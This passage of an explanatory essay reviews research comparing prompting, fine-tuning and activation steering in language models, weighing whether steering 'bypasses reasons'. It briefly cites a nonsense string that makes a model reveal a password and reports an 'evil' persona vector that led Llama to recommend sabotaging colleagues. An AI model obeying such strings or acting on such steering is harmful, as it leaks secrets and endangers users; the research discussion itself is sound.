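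Shen and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning on four classification tasks, using up to eight examples. A prompted model and a fine-tuned model shared fewer of their ten most likely next tokens than two prompted models given the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies of 36% to 49%. Fine-tuning on 512 gave 65% to 75%, roughly what prompting achieved with far fewer examples. They suggest that a prompted model may recognise a task it has already learned, while a fine-tuned model has to learn it from scratch.

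This evidence is strong against the claim that prompting matches ordinary fine-tuning, but weaker against the idea that the model does some gradient descent internally. Shen and colleagues tried fine-tuning the whole model and just one table of weights in a single layer. They acknowledge that they could not search every subset of the weights for one where fine-tuning would match prompting.

Dherin and colleagues have since revived the comparison in a form that avoids these objections. They add the tokens of a prompt one at a time, compute the implicit update after each, and show that every change from one update to the next has the form of a gradient descent step. This holds for any attention layer and any prompt, and it allows the order of the tokens to matter. But each step reduces a different error, defined by the step itself, so any sequence of weight changes can take this form. Dherin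 and colleagues concede this, and say the result is interesting because of what the individual steps measure.

There is also some experimental support. In a one-layer model trained on regression, the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as real fine-tuning updates on the same examples, and the errors fell at a similar rate. But this is another regression model, so the result does not address the objection that language models behave differently.

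### The same facts in a prompt and in training

If reading a prompt were like being fine-tuned on it, a model should be able to draw the same conclusions from a text either way. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). One of their datasets, from earlier work, describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always comes before the description. In the test, the model sees the description and has to choose the right name from four.

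The model was right almost every time with the whole dataset in its prompt, but after fine-tuning on the 3,600 training examples it was almost never right, much worse than guessing. Whatever the description, the fine-tuned model always favored names that had appeared at the end of a sentence in training.

The gap was smaller on other tests. Lampinen and colleagues made up 100 comparisons between nonsense creatures, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and asked the model for the reverse. Prompting still did better than fine-tuning. It also did clearly better on syllogisms, where the model was told that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and had to work out that all troff are yomp. They also built a large web of facts about 110 categories with invented names. Fine-tuning on these facts allowed some reversals, perhaps because other facts in the web implied the same answer. When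 the training text gave only one fact about a category, prompting had almost no advantage.

Lampinen and colleagues then had a model read the training text in its prompt and write down what followed from it. Adding these inferences to the training data closed most of the gap, and sometimes made fine-tuning work better than prompting. The original text therefore contained the information needed for the conclusions, but the model often failed to draw them when trained on that text alone. The main limitation is that they tested only one model, which is now old, though other researchers have found the failure on reversals in several models.

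Fine-tuning sometimes works better than prompting. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, using artificial languages whose sentences are strings of symbols built by nested rules. They gave 18 open models up to 1,024 strings from a language, either in the prompt or as training data. They then tested whether each model assigned higher probability to new correct strings than to incorrect ones, some of which differed by only a few symbols. Fine-tuning did better on the language the examples came from, and the two methods did equally well on other languages. Changing which symbols a language used affected the results of prompting but not those of fine-tuning.

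Inferring facts about celebrities is a different task from picking up patterns in artificial languages, so it isn't surprising that a different method did better on each. For premise 3, it matters more that the two methods' results became less similar as the models improved. Ghosh and colleagues found that a prompted model and a fine-tuned one agreed well on which strings were likely when both had only partly learned a language, but less well once they had seen more examples and become proficient.

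None of this contradicts the identity. For any prompt and token, some change of weights would have the same effect as the prompt, but training on the prompt's text will not necessarily find that change.

### How much implicit fine-tuning supports

A block can produce the same output with a prompt and unchanged weights as it does with altered weights and no prompt. So the fact that prompts leave the stored weights alone can't matter much morally by itself. A critic who claims that steering bypasses reasons needs to identify a feature of steering, other than its altering the model, that makes it do so.

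But the identity doesn't support the move from there to step 4, that prompting and steering do not differ in kind. Suppose two people want a model to reveal a password. One explains that she is the account's owner and offers proof. The other pastes in a nonsense string that happens to work. Both prompts have an implicit weight update. If having such an update were enough to make an influence bypass reasons, the owner's explanation would bypass them too. If it isn't enough, the update that steering has doesn't show whether steering bypasses reasons.

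How a prompt produces its updates may matter more than the fact that it produces them. The model recomputes *δ* for every token, using the prompt and everything that has followed it. This is how a prompted model can drop the emojis when the conversation reveals that the reader is a judge rather than a six-year-old. A fixed steering vector can't adjust in this way. An engineer could vary the vector during the conversation, but she would need a way to work out how it should change in response to new information, which a prompted model does without her help.

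The celebrity experiment suggests another difference to look for. The model could use a fact in the prompt to draw conclusions that the text never stated, which is part of what we expect when a person takes in a consideration. It often could not do this when the fact was in its training data instead. Lampinen and colleagues did not test steering vectors, so we don't know whether a vector built from sentences about Daphne Barrington would help a model name the director of "A Journey Through Time" or only make it more likely to mention her.

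## Proofs about whether steering and prompts can reach the same internal state

Step 4 of the argument from shared mechanism is that prompting and steering do not differ in kind. One way to test this is to ask whether they can put a model into the same internal states. Steering might be able to produce every internal state that a prompt can, even if prompts cannot produce most of the states that steering can.

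Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove that under restrictive assumptions, steering one token can have exactly the same effect as adding a token to the prompt. Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered state almost surely matches no prompt. Their result does not by itself refute step 4, because almost any change to an activation, however tiny, would also produce a state that matches no prompt.

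### Making one token do the work of two

Dherin and colleagues' identity lets an engineer copy a prompt's effect on one token in one block, but every token needs a new vector. Zhu and Zhu consider a different edit. Suppose a question about evening habits ends with "habit" and is followed by the one-token instruction "Emojis". Every token of the answer can use information from both. The engineer deletes "Emojis" and wants to change the activation of "habit" so that a later token gets from "habit" alone what it would have got from both.

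For a single attention head, she can. The head turns each token's score into a weight by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the score, and its output is the average of the values in proportion to these weights. Suppose a later token sees the following, where the numbers are invented and each value is one number instead of a list:

| Token | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four other tokens | 0 each | 1 each | 1 each |
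| "habit" | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| "Emojis" | 1.099 | 3 | 6 |

With the instruction, the head's output is

(4 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 3 × 6) / (4 + 1 + 3) = 3

Without it, the output is (4 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (4 + 1) = 1.2. To get back to 3, the engineer gives "habit" the combined weight of the two tokens, 1 + 3 = 4, and their weighted average value, (1 × 2 + 3 × 6) / 4 = 5. The output is then

(4 × 1 + 4 × 5) / (4 + 4) = 3

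Suppose each activation has just two numbers, which the head uses as the score and the value. Then "habit" is (0, 2), and the engineer needs it to be (1.386, 5), because *e* to the power of 1.386 is 4. So she adds the vector (1.386, 3). In general, the vector is

*r* = [*a*₂ / (*a*₁ + *a*₂)] (*h*₂ − *h*₁) + *cz*

Here *h*₁ and *a*₁ are the activation and weight of the existing token, *h*₂ and *a*₂ are those of the token in the deleted instruction, and *z* is a direction that changes the score but not the value. The scalar *c* is set to make the new weight equal *a*₁ + *a*₂. In the example, *z* is (1, 0), the first term is ¾ × (1.099, 4) = (0.824, 3), and *c* is 0.562.

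The theorem requires only that some such *z* exists. This should usually be easy to satisfy, because a head's values contain far fewer numbers than the activations it computes them from, so many changes to an activation do not change the value.

### What the theorem leaves out

Zhu and Zhu assume that the activations of the later token and all the unedited tokens are the same whether the engineer adds the instruction or the vector. In a working model, this assumption fails as soon as the two runs differ anywhere, because later layers then receive different inputs. The theorem also covers only one layer and leaves out the rescaling of activations and each token's position. Zhu and Zhu say they do not establish equivalence for whole models.

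Even within one layer, the same vector has to suit every head. Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads in which each head has a vector that works for it, but no vector works for both. (In some other cases, the errors in different heads cancel when the layer combines their outputs.)

The vector also has to work for more than one later token. Suppose the next token of the answer has a query that doubles every score. The weight of "Emojis" rises from 3 to 9, and the weight of the steered "habit" rises from 4 to 16. The output is now 60/14, or about 4.3, with the instruction and 84/20, or 4.2, with the vector, so the two are close but no longer match exactly.

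Zhu and Zhu prove that the match still holds for a new query if two ratios stay the same: the weight of "Emojis" relative to "habit", and the weight of "habit" after steering relative to its weight before. Otherwise, the error is at most proportional to the query's distance from the queries that preserve the match. Each extra instruction token or steered token can add another ratio that has to stay the same, so fewer queries preserve the match.

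The researchers checked this on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, an open model, using its real attention computation, including rescaling and position information. The errors tended to grow with more prompt tokens or more steered tokens. This matters for the moral question because arguments are long, while the theorem works best for one-token instructions, which are the prompts least likely to give a model a reason.

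### Steering only the first token or few

A prompt comes before the answer, but engineers often add a steering vector at every token the model writes. Zhu and Zhu tested steering only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four, and then letting the model continue unsteered. They used ordinary difference-in-means vectors for these tests because the vector in their theorem depends on the prompt and on which later token attends to it.

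They tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on five tasks. Three tasks aimed to make answers safe, positive or polite. In the other two, the model had to write the final answer to a maths problem either in a box or in plain text. For each method, they chose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's score on a test of general ability.

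Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout and usually damaged general ability less, though steering throughout sometimes changed the behaviour more. Ordinary instructions worked well for politeness, positive answers and boxed answers, but steering worked better for safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models already tend to put maths answers in boxes, so an instruction to use plain text has to overcome that tendency.

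Editing fewer tokens can require a stronger edit. If one of two steered tokens receives a quarter of their combined attention, then editing only that token must be about four times as strong to have the same effect on the attention head's output as editing both.

The maths results are the most surprising. The model works through the problem before it writes the final answer, yet an edit made before this reasoning started still affected the answer's format.

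This makes steering less different from prompting in one respect. An engineer who steers throughout keeps adding the emoji vector even after the user corrects the reader's age, but one who edits only a single token at the start adds nothing after the correction. The edited token stays in the context, and later tokens can draw on it heavily or hardly at all, as they can with a word in the prompt. We don't know whether the model would then drop the emojis, because none of the five tasks includes a correction partway through.

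It is also unclear why the effect lasts. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the edit may alter some lasting internal state, or that the model's own words may carry the effect forward. For example, an answer that opens with three emojis is likely to keep using them, whatever caused the first three. If the second explanation is right, the steering directly affects only the opening, and the model then continues from that text as usual.

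### Why different prompts give different activations

The proof in the other direction starts from a result about unsteered models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, two different prompts give different activations at the last token. "Injective" means that no two inputs share an output.

Suppose a model has a single weight, *θ*, and each activation is a single number. The prompt "cat" gives *θ*², and the prompt "dog" gives 2*θ*. These are equal only if *θ* is 0 or 2. If a computer could draw *θ* at random from a bell curve over all the real numbers, the two prompts could give the same activation, but the probability would be zero because two single points make up none of the area under the curve.

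The real proof has the same structure:

1. Take any two prompts and write the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights.
2. Show that this function is real-analytic, which roughly means that it is smooth enough for its behaviour in any small region to determine it everywhere. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
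3. Find one setting of the weights at which the two activations differ. This rules out a function that is zero everywhere.
4. Show that training can stretch and bend the space of possible weights but can't squash a region with volume onto a set without any.

Someone could still create a collision deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in working models. They compared about five billion pairs from 100,000 prompts and found no two prompts with the same last-token activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 at the last.

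### Why a steered state almost surely matches no prompt

Prompts are countable, meaning that they could in principle all be put in a numbered list, even with no limit on their length. Each prompt adds only a few points to the set of activations that an unedited model can produce. Mishra and colleagues call the gaps between these points holes, and prove that steering almost surely moves an activation into one. They consider three ways of choosing the steering vector, which is the same at every token.

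If the steering vector is drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the steered activation has probability zero of matching any prompt's natural activation, because prompts can produce only a countable set of activations. The proof adapts the one by Nikolaou and colleagues, replacing the distance between two prompts' activations with the distance between a steered activation and another prompt's natural one.

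A difference-in-means vector isn't random, because the engineer computes it from the model's own activations. If each side of the contrast has only one prompt, adding the vector can reproduce a prompt's activations. Adding "Love" minus "Hate" at strength 1 to the activations of "Hate" gives exactly the activations of "Love". Mishra and colleagues exclude this case by requiring at least two prompts on each side. With averaging, the result usually no longer matches a prompt's activations. In the example with invented emoji numbers, adding (4, 0, 0) to the activation for "Use no emojis, because the reader is an adult" changes it from (1, 1, 2) to (5, 1, 2). None of the six prompts gives that activation, and the matching prompt about a six-year-old gives (5, 3, 2).

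They also assume that the prompts vary in length and that no position has the same token in all the prompts on one side. They say that every practical contrast set meets these conditions, but that can't be right as stated, because the emoji prompts, for example, all begin with "Use". The problem is probably in the wording of the assumption rather than in the result, since the proof needs only one setting of the weights at which the steered and natural activations differ, and there are many.

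Finally, an engineer could choose a vector to match another prompt's activation. She would subtract the activation she has from the one she wants and add the difference. Mishra and colleagues prove that the match almost surely fails at the next token. For example, matching the other prompt might require adding (0, 2, 0) at "evening" and (1, 0, −1) at "habit", but she adds the same vector at both.

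If the engineer could choose a new vector for every token, she could stay on target throughout. So this last theorem separates prompts from a fixed vector added repeatedly, but not from every way of editing activations.

### Trying to turn steered states back into text

If different prompts give different activations, it should be possible to recover a prompt from its activations. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SipIt. SipIt tries tokens from the vocabulary in the first position until one gives the recorded activation, keeps that token, and does the same for the next position. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small's activations without error.

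Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on steered activations from three small models: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B. They steered the models with persona vectors for an evil character and used ten questions, including how to get ahead in a career quickly. Without steering, Llama's answer to that question was to set clear goals and build a strong network. With the vector added at a middle layer, its answer was to waste no time on mediocre people and not hesitate to sabotage anyone in the way.

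SipIt recovered every question from the natural activations. It failed at the first token on the steered activations, for every question and every model. Mishra and colleagues then made SipIt choose the nearest token at each position. In most cases this reproduced the original question exactly, and the model answered the reconstructed text as if unsteered. Even large steering strengths did not make the activations resemble those of a different question.

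They take this as evidence that no other prompt could imitate the vector's effect. But the test covers only prompts of the same length as the original, and it stops at the first token. The model has no earlier text to draw on there, so the test has only one natural activation per vocabulary entry to compare with. A user who wanted ruthless career advice would more likely put an instruction before the question, which would lengthen the prompt and move the question to later positions.

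We should also expect to be able to recover the original question after applying a useful steering vector. The model still needs the information that the question is about careers, so the vector can't erase the difference between "career" and other words. An instruction to be ruthless presumably preserves that difference too.

Mishra and colleagues acknowledge the restriction on length. They also tried putting examples before the question, and adding more examples moved the activations further from the steered ones. This counts against one way of finding a matching prompt, but as they say, it can't rule out every other prompt.

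### What "almost surely" is worth

Suppose an engineer adds random noise to an activation, changing each entry by at most a billionth. The argument about random vectors holds however small the vectors are, so almost surely no prompt produces exactly the new state. Yet the model will nearly always write the same text as it would have without the noise.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt can still recover the original prompt from noisy activations if the noise at each token is less than half the smallest distance between the activations that different tokens would give at that position. So a state that no prompt produces exactly can still be close enough to one prompt's state to identify that prompt.

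Ordinary computing adds this sort of noise, because small differences in the arithmetic can slightly change the activations when a computer processes several prompts together. In most of their tests, Mishra and colleagues therefore did not require an exact match, and accepted a token if its activation was much closer than the next best candidate's. If leaving the exact set of prompt activations were enough to bypass a model's reasons, a company might bypass them just by processing several users' prompts together.

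Computers also store numbers with limited precision. If Llama 3.1 8B stores each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation with 16 bits, the activation has 65,536 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes nearly 17 bits, so specifying a prompt of 4,000 tokens takes about 68,000 bits. There are therefore more 4,000-token prompts than possible activations, and some of these prompts must share a last-token activation. This means the theorem can't be literally true of the model on a computer, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes exact real numbers.

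Coarser rounding makes collisions easier to find. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in large sets of prompts at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Mishra and colleagues say their proof does not cover rounding, although their tests gave similar results on a 4-bit version of the Llama model.

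It would be more useful to know whether some prompt comes close to a given steered state, which Mishra and colleagues leave for future work. This would require a standard for what counts as close. Researchers could compare the distance between the two states with how far activations move when a user rewords a question without changing its meaning. But distance alone could mislead, because what matters is whether the two states have the same effect on later layers. In Zhu and Zhu's construction, no change in the direction *z*, however large, affects a head's values, while a small change in another direction might be enough to alter the answer.

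The emoji example shows how different states can have the same effect. The steered "habit" has the activation (1.386, 5), which belongs to neither "habit" nor "Emojis". A later token still gets 3 from the head, as it would with the instruction in the prompt. So the lack of an exact match at the edited token does not show that the edit does anything a prompt couldn't.

The result also doesn't show that prompts can't produce steered *behaviour*, though Mishra and colleagues sometimes put it that way. A model that follows an instruction to repeat the ruthless career advice word for word will write the same text from different activations. Mishra and colleagues are right to warn, however, that making a model do something by steering is not by itself evidence that a user could get it to do the same with text. They also use the result against a Bayesian account in which examples and steering both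 change a model's beliefs, but two different internal states could still express the same belief.

If someone showed that steered states are far from anything a prompt could produce, that would be a real difference between steering and prompting, and so a problem for step 4, but it wouldn't show that steering bypasses reasons. For example, a cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve with a small number of electrodes, in patterns that probably no sound would produce in a healthy ear. A smoker who has one can still listen to a doctor explain the figures on lung cancer, weigh what she says, and disagree. Conversely, a nonsense string that makes a model reveal a password gives it no reason to do so, even though the string produces, by definition, a state that a prompt can reach.

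## Measurements of what prompts and steering vectors change inside models

Steering almost surely produces an internal state that no prompt matches exactly. But the argument that prompts and steering share a mechanism depends less on an exact match than on how close the two states can come and whether later layers use them in the same way. In small open models, steering can come closer to a prompt's effect than a rewording of that prompt does. Yet some vectors that reliably change a model's answers seem to work quite differently from a prompt.

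### Where in an answer a prompt acts

Engineers who add the same vector at every token assume that every token needs the same change. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte tested whether prompts make the same change at every token. They instructed Llama 3.2 3B to be sycophantic, had it answer questions, and measured the shift this instruction caused at each token.

The size of the shift varied a great deal from token to token. In one conversation, a user complains that traditional holidays have become too commercial, and the model replies that it wholeheartedly agrees. The instruction had the strongest effects at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could become more or less sycophantic, and it barely affected many other tokens. This is to be expected because the model can go on to agree or disagree after "I", but there is only one sensible way to continue after "wholeheart".

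The instruction's effect also varied across layers. In some layers it added almost nothing, except at the first few tokens of the question, while in the layers between these it affected more tokens. For steering at a single layer, Heyman and Vandeputte mostly used the layers that had worked best in Chen and colleagues' tests of persona vectors. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the steering layer was the last one where the instruction still added much, or the one just after it.

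Ye and colleagues found a related pattern when they kept the steering method fixed and varied only the activations used to build the vector. Across three models and four families of tasks, the best vectors came from points where the model was about to produce the behaviour, not simply from text that already showed it. Their prompt about the assistant's dog ends at such a point, with the words "settle down with my". A vector recorded there reflects what the model is about to write, so it may leave out whatever made "dog" the obvious next word.

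### Training steering to imitate a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte then built a steering method that can act more strongly on some tokens than on others. It replaces an activation *h* with

*h′* = *h* + *α* *λ*(*h*) *z*

where *z* is a fixed vector, *α* sets the overall strength, and *λ*(*h*) is a number computed from the activation itself:

*λ*(*h*) = max(0, *w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* · *h* is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the lists *w* and *h*, and *b* is a single number. When the sum is negative, *λ* is zero and the edit does not change the token.

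To train the method for one trait, they collected and filtered the model's answers as Chen and colleagues do for persona vectors, using 20 questions and five instructions. They then adjusted *w*, *b* and *z* so that steering without the instruction produced activations as close as possible to those the instruction produced. One version of the method edits a single layer and another edits every layer.

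They measured the remaining gap as a relative error:

relative error = length of (prompt's shift − steering's shift) / length of prompt's shift

Suppose an instruction to use emojis shifts an activation by (4, 3, 0), which has length 5. The emoji vector (4, 0, 0) misses this by (0, 3, 0), which has length 3, so its relative error is 3/5 = 0.6. An unsteered model misses the whole shift, so its relative error is 1. Steering with an error of 1 therefore brings the activation no closer to its prompted state, and steering with a higher error moves it further away. At a token where the instruction shifts the activation by only (0.5, 0, 0), the same vector overshoots by 3.5, so its relative error is 3.5/0.5 = 7.

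Heyman and Vandeputte also calculated the error between the effects of differently worded instructions for the same trait. For sycophancy, the version that edits every layer was closer to an instruction's effect than the other instructions were, from layer 10 of Llama 3.2 3B onwards. They report similar trends for other traits and for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

This is probably the best evidence for step 4 of the argument, that prompting and steering do not differ in kind. By this measure, the imitation differs from a prompt less than two wordings of the same instruction differ from each other, and hardly anyone would say that those two wordings influence a model in different ways.

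The comparison favours the imitation, though, because Heyman and Vandeputte trained it on all five instructions, and the average of several shifts tends to be closer to each shift than the shifts are to each other. If two instructions shift an activation by (3, 1) and (3, −1), the shifts are 2 apart, but each is only 1 from their average, (3, 0). Heyman and Vandeputte also measured the error on answers that the model had written under the instruction. An instruction to be sycophantic is a poor example of a reason, and we don't know whether the imitation would stay as close if the user's next message gave the model a reason to behave differently.

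The results also show that looking only at the layer where an engineer adds a vector can be misleading. When steering edited a single layer, the relative error at that layer rose above 1, meaning the edited activation was further from the prompted one than an unsteered activation was. The error fell below 1 in later layers. When a fixed vector was added at layer 16, its effect at layer 26 had begun to vary between tokens much as a prompt's does. An edit that looks unnatural at the layer where it is made may therefore have a more natural effect in later layers. The vectors are also a poor guide to the activations they produce, since two methods that edit every layer produced similar activations with very different vectors.

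### Traits and instructions

Closer imitation mostly produced better steering for personality traits. The table shows a judge model's scores, out of 100, for how strongly answers displayed a trait, averaged over evil, sycophancy and making things up. Heyman and Vandeputte set each steering method's strength so that its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones.

| Model | Prompt | Difference-in-means vector, one layer | Imitation, one layer | Imitation, every layer |
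|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 28.9 | 66.8 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7 | 30.2 | 74.7 | 96.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.6 | 34.8 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

Varying the strength from token to token mattered mainly for edits to a single layer. Fixed vectors at every layer, also trained to match the prompted activations, scored 95.8, 91.3 and 83.6.

Formatting instructions, such as writing in lower case or dividing an answer into sections, were harder to imitate with steering. A script checked whether the answers obeyed 12 types of instruction. The percentages below compare prompting with the best steering method for each model.

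| Model | Prompt | Best steering method |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 72.5 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 | 68.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 69.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 | 71.9 |

Five of the 12 types include a detail that changes from one request to the next, such as the number of sections. A vector trained on requests for both two and three sections can't specify which number to produce, as a prompt can. When these five types were excluded, steering did better than prompting in three of the four models. Prompting still did better in Gemma 2 9B, with 85.4% against 78.7%.

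For these tasks, steering usually worked better when the edits were trained to make the desired answer likely than when they were trained to match the prompted activations. For several types of instruction, training hardly reduced the mismatch in activations, which suggests that adding more or less of one vector can't reproduce what the instruction does. A steered model can therefore follow an instruction while its activations remain quite unlike those of a model given that instruction in its prompt.

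*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a similar split. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4, against 89.1 for prompting. The paper suggests that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but struggles to supply knowledge or a complex identity. If that is right, steering may be worst at imitating prompts that present arguments, which matter most to the moral question. An argument depends on particular facts, so in this respect it is more like a request for exactly three sections than an instruction to be cheerful.

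### Side effects on coherence and ability

Steering can also make a model worse at other things. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, tests for this in a limited way. It covers 500 concepts, and a judge model gives each answer a score from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, for answering the question and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

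An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. In the original results for Gemma 2 9B, prompting averaged 1.075 and difference-in-means vectors 0.322.

The imitation method with edits at every layer has since scored higher than prompting on this test. In Heyman and Vandeputte's own runs, it scored 1.120 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 1.054 for prompting. On Gemma 2 2B, it scored 0.871, compared with 0.720 for prompting, but its average score for answering the question was lower, at 1.427 compared with 1.760.

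Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models. Their eleven measures cover a wider range of side effects, including changes in fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and compliance with harmful requests. Any activation steering method that outperformed prompting at making a model express a concept also caused more side effects on average. On Gemma 2 9B, the imitation method raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 but lowered performance on the eleven measures by an average of 12% of their range.

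The figures for Gemma 2 2B, from a smaller test on 50 concepts, show the cost in more detail:

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Imitation, every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

When Yang and colleagues repeated this test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the difference-in-means vector changed the concept score by about as much as in English, but it reduced fluency more than twice as much. Prompting still hardly reduced fluency.

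It is hard to know how much of the gap between prompting and the imitation method comes from strength alone. Side effects generally grew as Yang and colleagues steered more strongly, and an answer filled with one concept has less space to address the question. Some weak edits improved the model's performance on tasks unrelated to the concept. Researchers can't directly set the strength of a prompt, so there may be no prompt as strong as the imitation to compare it with. The average also gives all eleven measures equal weight, which is convenient but arbitrary.

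Yang and colleagues describe two other recent benchmarks that are narrower. *SteeringSafety* tests whether steering one behaviour changes others that matter for safety, and *FaithSteer-BENCH* tests whether steering stays reliable when conditions change.

Side effects can make steering a worse choice than prompting without showing that it bypasses reasons. If a drug stops a smoker's cravings but also damages his memory, the damage is a separate objection from the claim that the drug bypasses his reasons. The loss of relevance may be closer to the moral question, because a steered model that strays from the request is responding less to what the user said. But prompting also caused some loss of relevance, so this would be a difference of degree.

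### An edit that the next step uses correctly

Two runs of a model can reach the same answer in different ways. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) designed a puzzle to reveal this difference. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to follow a walk through eight states, each a combination of one of four regions and one of two phases, P or R. The model reads a list of moves and writes the region and phase after each move. The region depends only on which moves have occurred, while the phase also depends on their order, so the model has to keep track of it.

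Suppose the model has just written P, and in the current region move Q keeps the phase while move T switches it. The researchers leave the letter P in the text but edit its activation to resemble that of an R. The edit is the difference between the mean R state and the mean P state, restricted to the 16 directions that best separate the two. If the model treats the phase as R, it should write R after move Q and P after move T. An edit that merely pushed the model towards writing R would produce R after either move.

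The next phase was the one that follows from the edited value in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another. Shih and colleagues ran several controls:

- **Other directions.** They made edits in 16 random directions, or in directions outside the chosen 16. The model followed the edited value in only about 2% of cases, so the main result doesn't come from disturbing the activation in just any way.
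- **A different move.** They kept the edit the same and changed the next move. The model's answer changed with the move. It gave the right phase for the actual move more often than the phase that the other move would have produced, by 57 and 68 percentage points.
- **A borrowed activation.** They copied an activation from another run in which the phase really was R, but in which the next move led to a different result. If the activation carried a ready-made answer, the model should have repeated the result of that run. Instead, it followed the move in front of it in 80% and 90% of cases.
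- **Different training.** They made the same edit in the original model and in one trained to give only the final state. Both performed at chance, even though a simple classifier could read the current phase from their activations perfectly. Information can be present in an activation without the model using it in this way.

A version of Mistral 7B trained on the same puzzle followed the edited phase in 93% and 94% of cases. In most of these tests, the researchers supplied the correct states up to the edit. When the first model wrote the states itself, it followed the edited phase in 66% and 90% of cases, and its final answer agreed with the edit in 72% and 85%. The 66% was below the 70% threshold the researchers had set in advance.

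The model could compute with the edited information, since the same edit had different, correct consequences depending on the next move. But the information was a single choice between P and R, in a model trained to write out every step. An ordinary model may not store a belief about smoking, or about a reader's age, in such a convenient form.

### Function vectors that push much harder than a prompt

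Shih and colleagues next tested whether function vectors work in the same way. The one they built for the puzzle produced the intended next phase in 64% of cases, compared with 80% for the earlier edit. But only about 6% to 13% of the vector, measured by squared length, lay in the 16 directions that had worked before. The two edits therefore made largely different changes to the activation, despite having similar effects on the answers. The researchers say they can't rule out that later layers converted one change into the other.

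They then tested two ordinary tasks, putting verbs into the past tense with Qwen2.5 7B and translating English words into Spanish with Llama 3.1 8B. Each correct prompt contained ten examples followed by a new word. As in Todd and colleagues' method, they shuffled the examples' answers and then tried to restore the right answer by changing the last token's activation.

The scores below measure how much each change favoured the right answer over a wrong one. A score of 1 is the improvement from copying the activation that the correct examples produce and copying it again at every later layer. This procedure led both models to prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts.

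| Change to the last token's activation | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy from the correct prompt, at all remaining layers | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Copy from the correct prompt, at one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the function vector at its chosen strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add the function vector, shrunk to natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the other task's vector, equally large | 0.665 | −0.028 |
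| Add a random vector, equally large | 0.175 | −0.316 |

"Natural size" is the size of the change that correct examples cause at the same token and layer. The effective function vectors were 77 times natural size in Qwen and 26 times natural size in Llama. At natural size, they had almost no effect. Copying the real activation from the correct prompt at only one layer also had almost no effect. So an effective function vector does not work by recreating the state that the examples would have produced at that point.

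The last two rows test whether a vector's direction matters or only its size. In Llama, the task's own vector was the only large one that clearly helped. In Qwen, the vector for translation into Spanish helped with the past tense slightly more than the past-tense vector did, though the Spanish vector presumably gave the model no information about the past tense.

In another test, the researchers added a vector and then subtracted it some layers later. The effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, which suggests that the model had not quickly turned it into a lasting record of the task. The result is hard to interpret without the same test on the shift a prompt produces. The model might depend on that shift for just as many layers.

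In another test, the models answered with one of two arbitrary labels, and the prompt swapped which label stood for the right answer. Without steering, Qwen followed the prompt's assignment in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%. The steering vector's effect did not switch with the assignment, and part of it continued to favour or disfavour the same label. If the vector had represented which answer was right, its effect should have adapted to the new labels.

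The ratios of 77 and 26 might be much smaller if measured at a later layer. The researchers added the function vectors at block 7 in Qwen and block 8 in Llama, but built them from the outputs of attention heads in later layers. Those heads have not yet run at the blocks where the vectors were added, so the correct examples have probably had only a small effect on the last token there. Shih and colleagues also left the shuffled examples in place when they copied a single activation, so later layers could read those examples again. They acknowledge that the task might be stored at other tokens or spread over several layers. They tested one task in each model, at a setting they had chosen because steering worked well there, so the contrast between Qwen and Llama may come from the tasks rather than the models.

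### The same label for different edits

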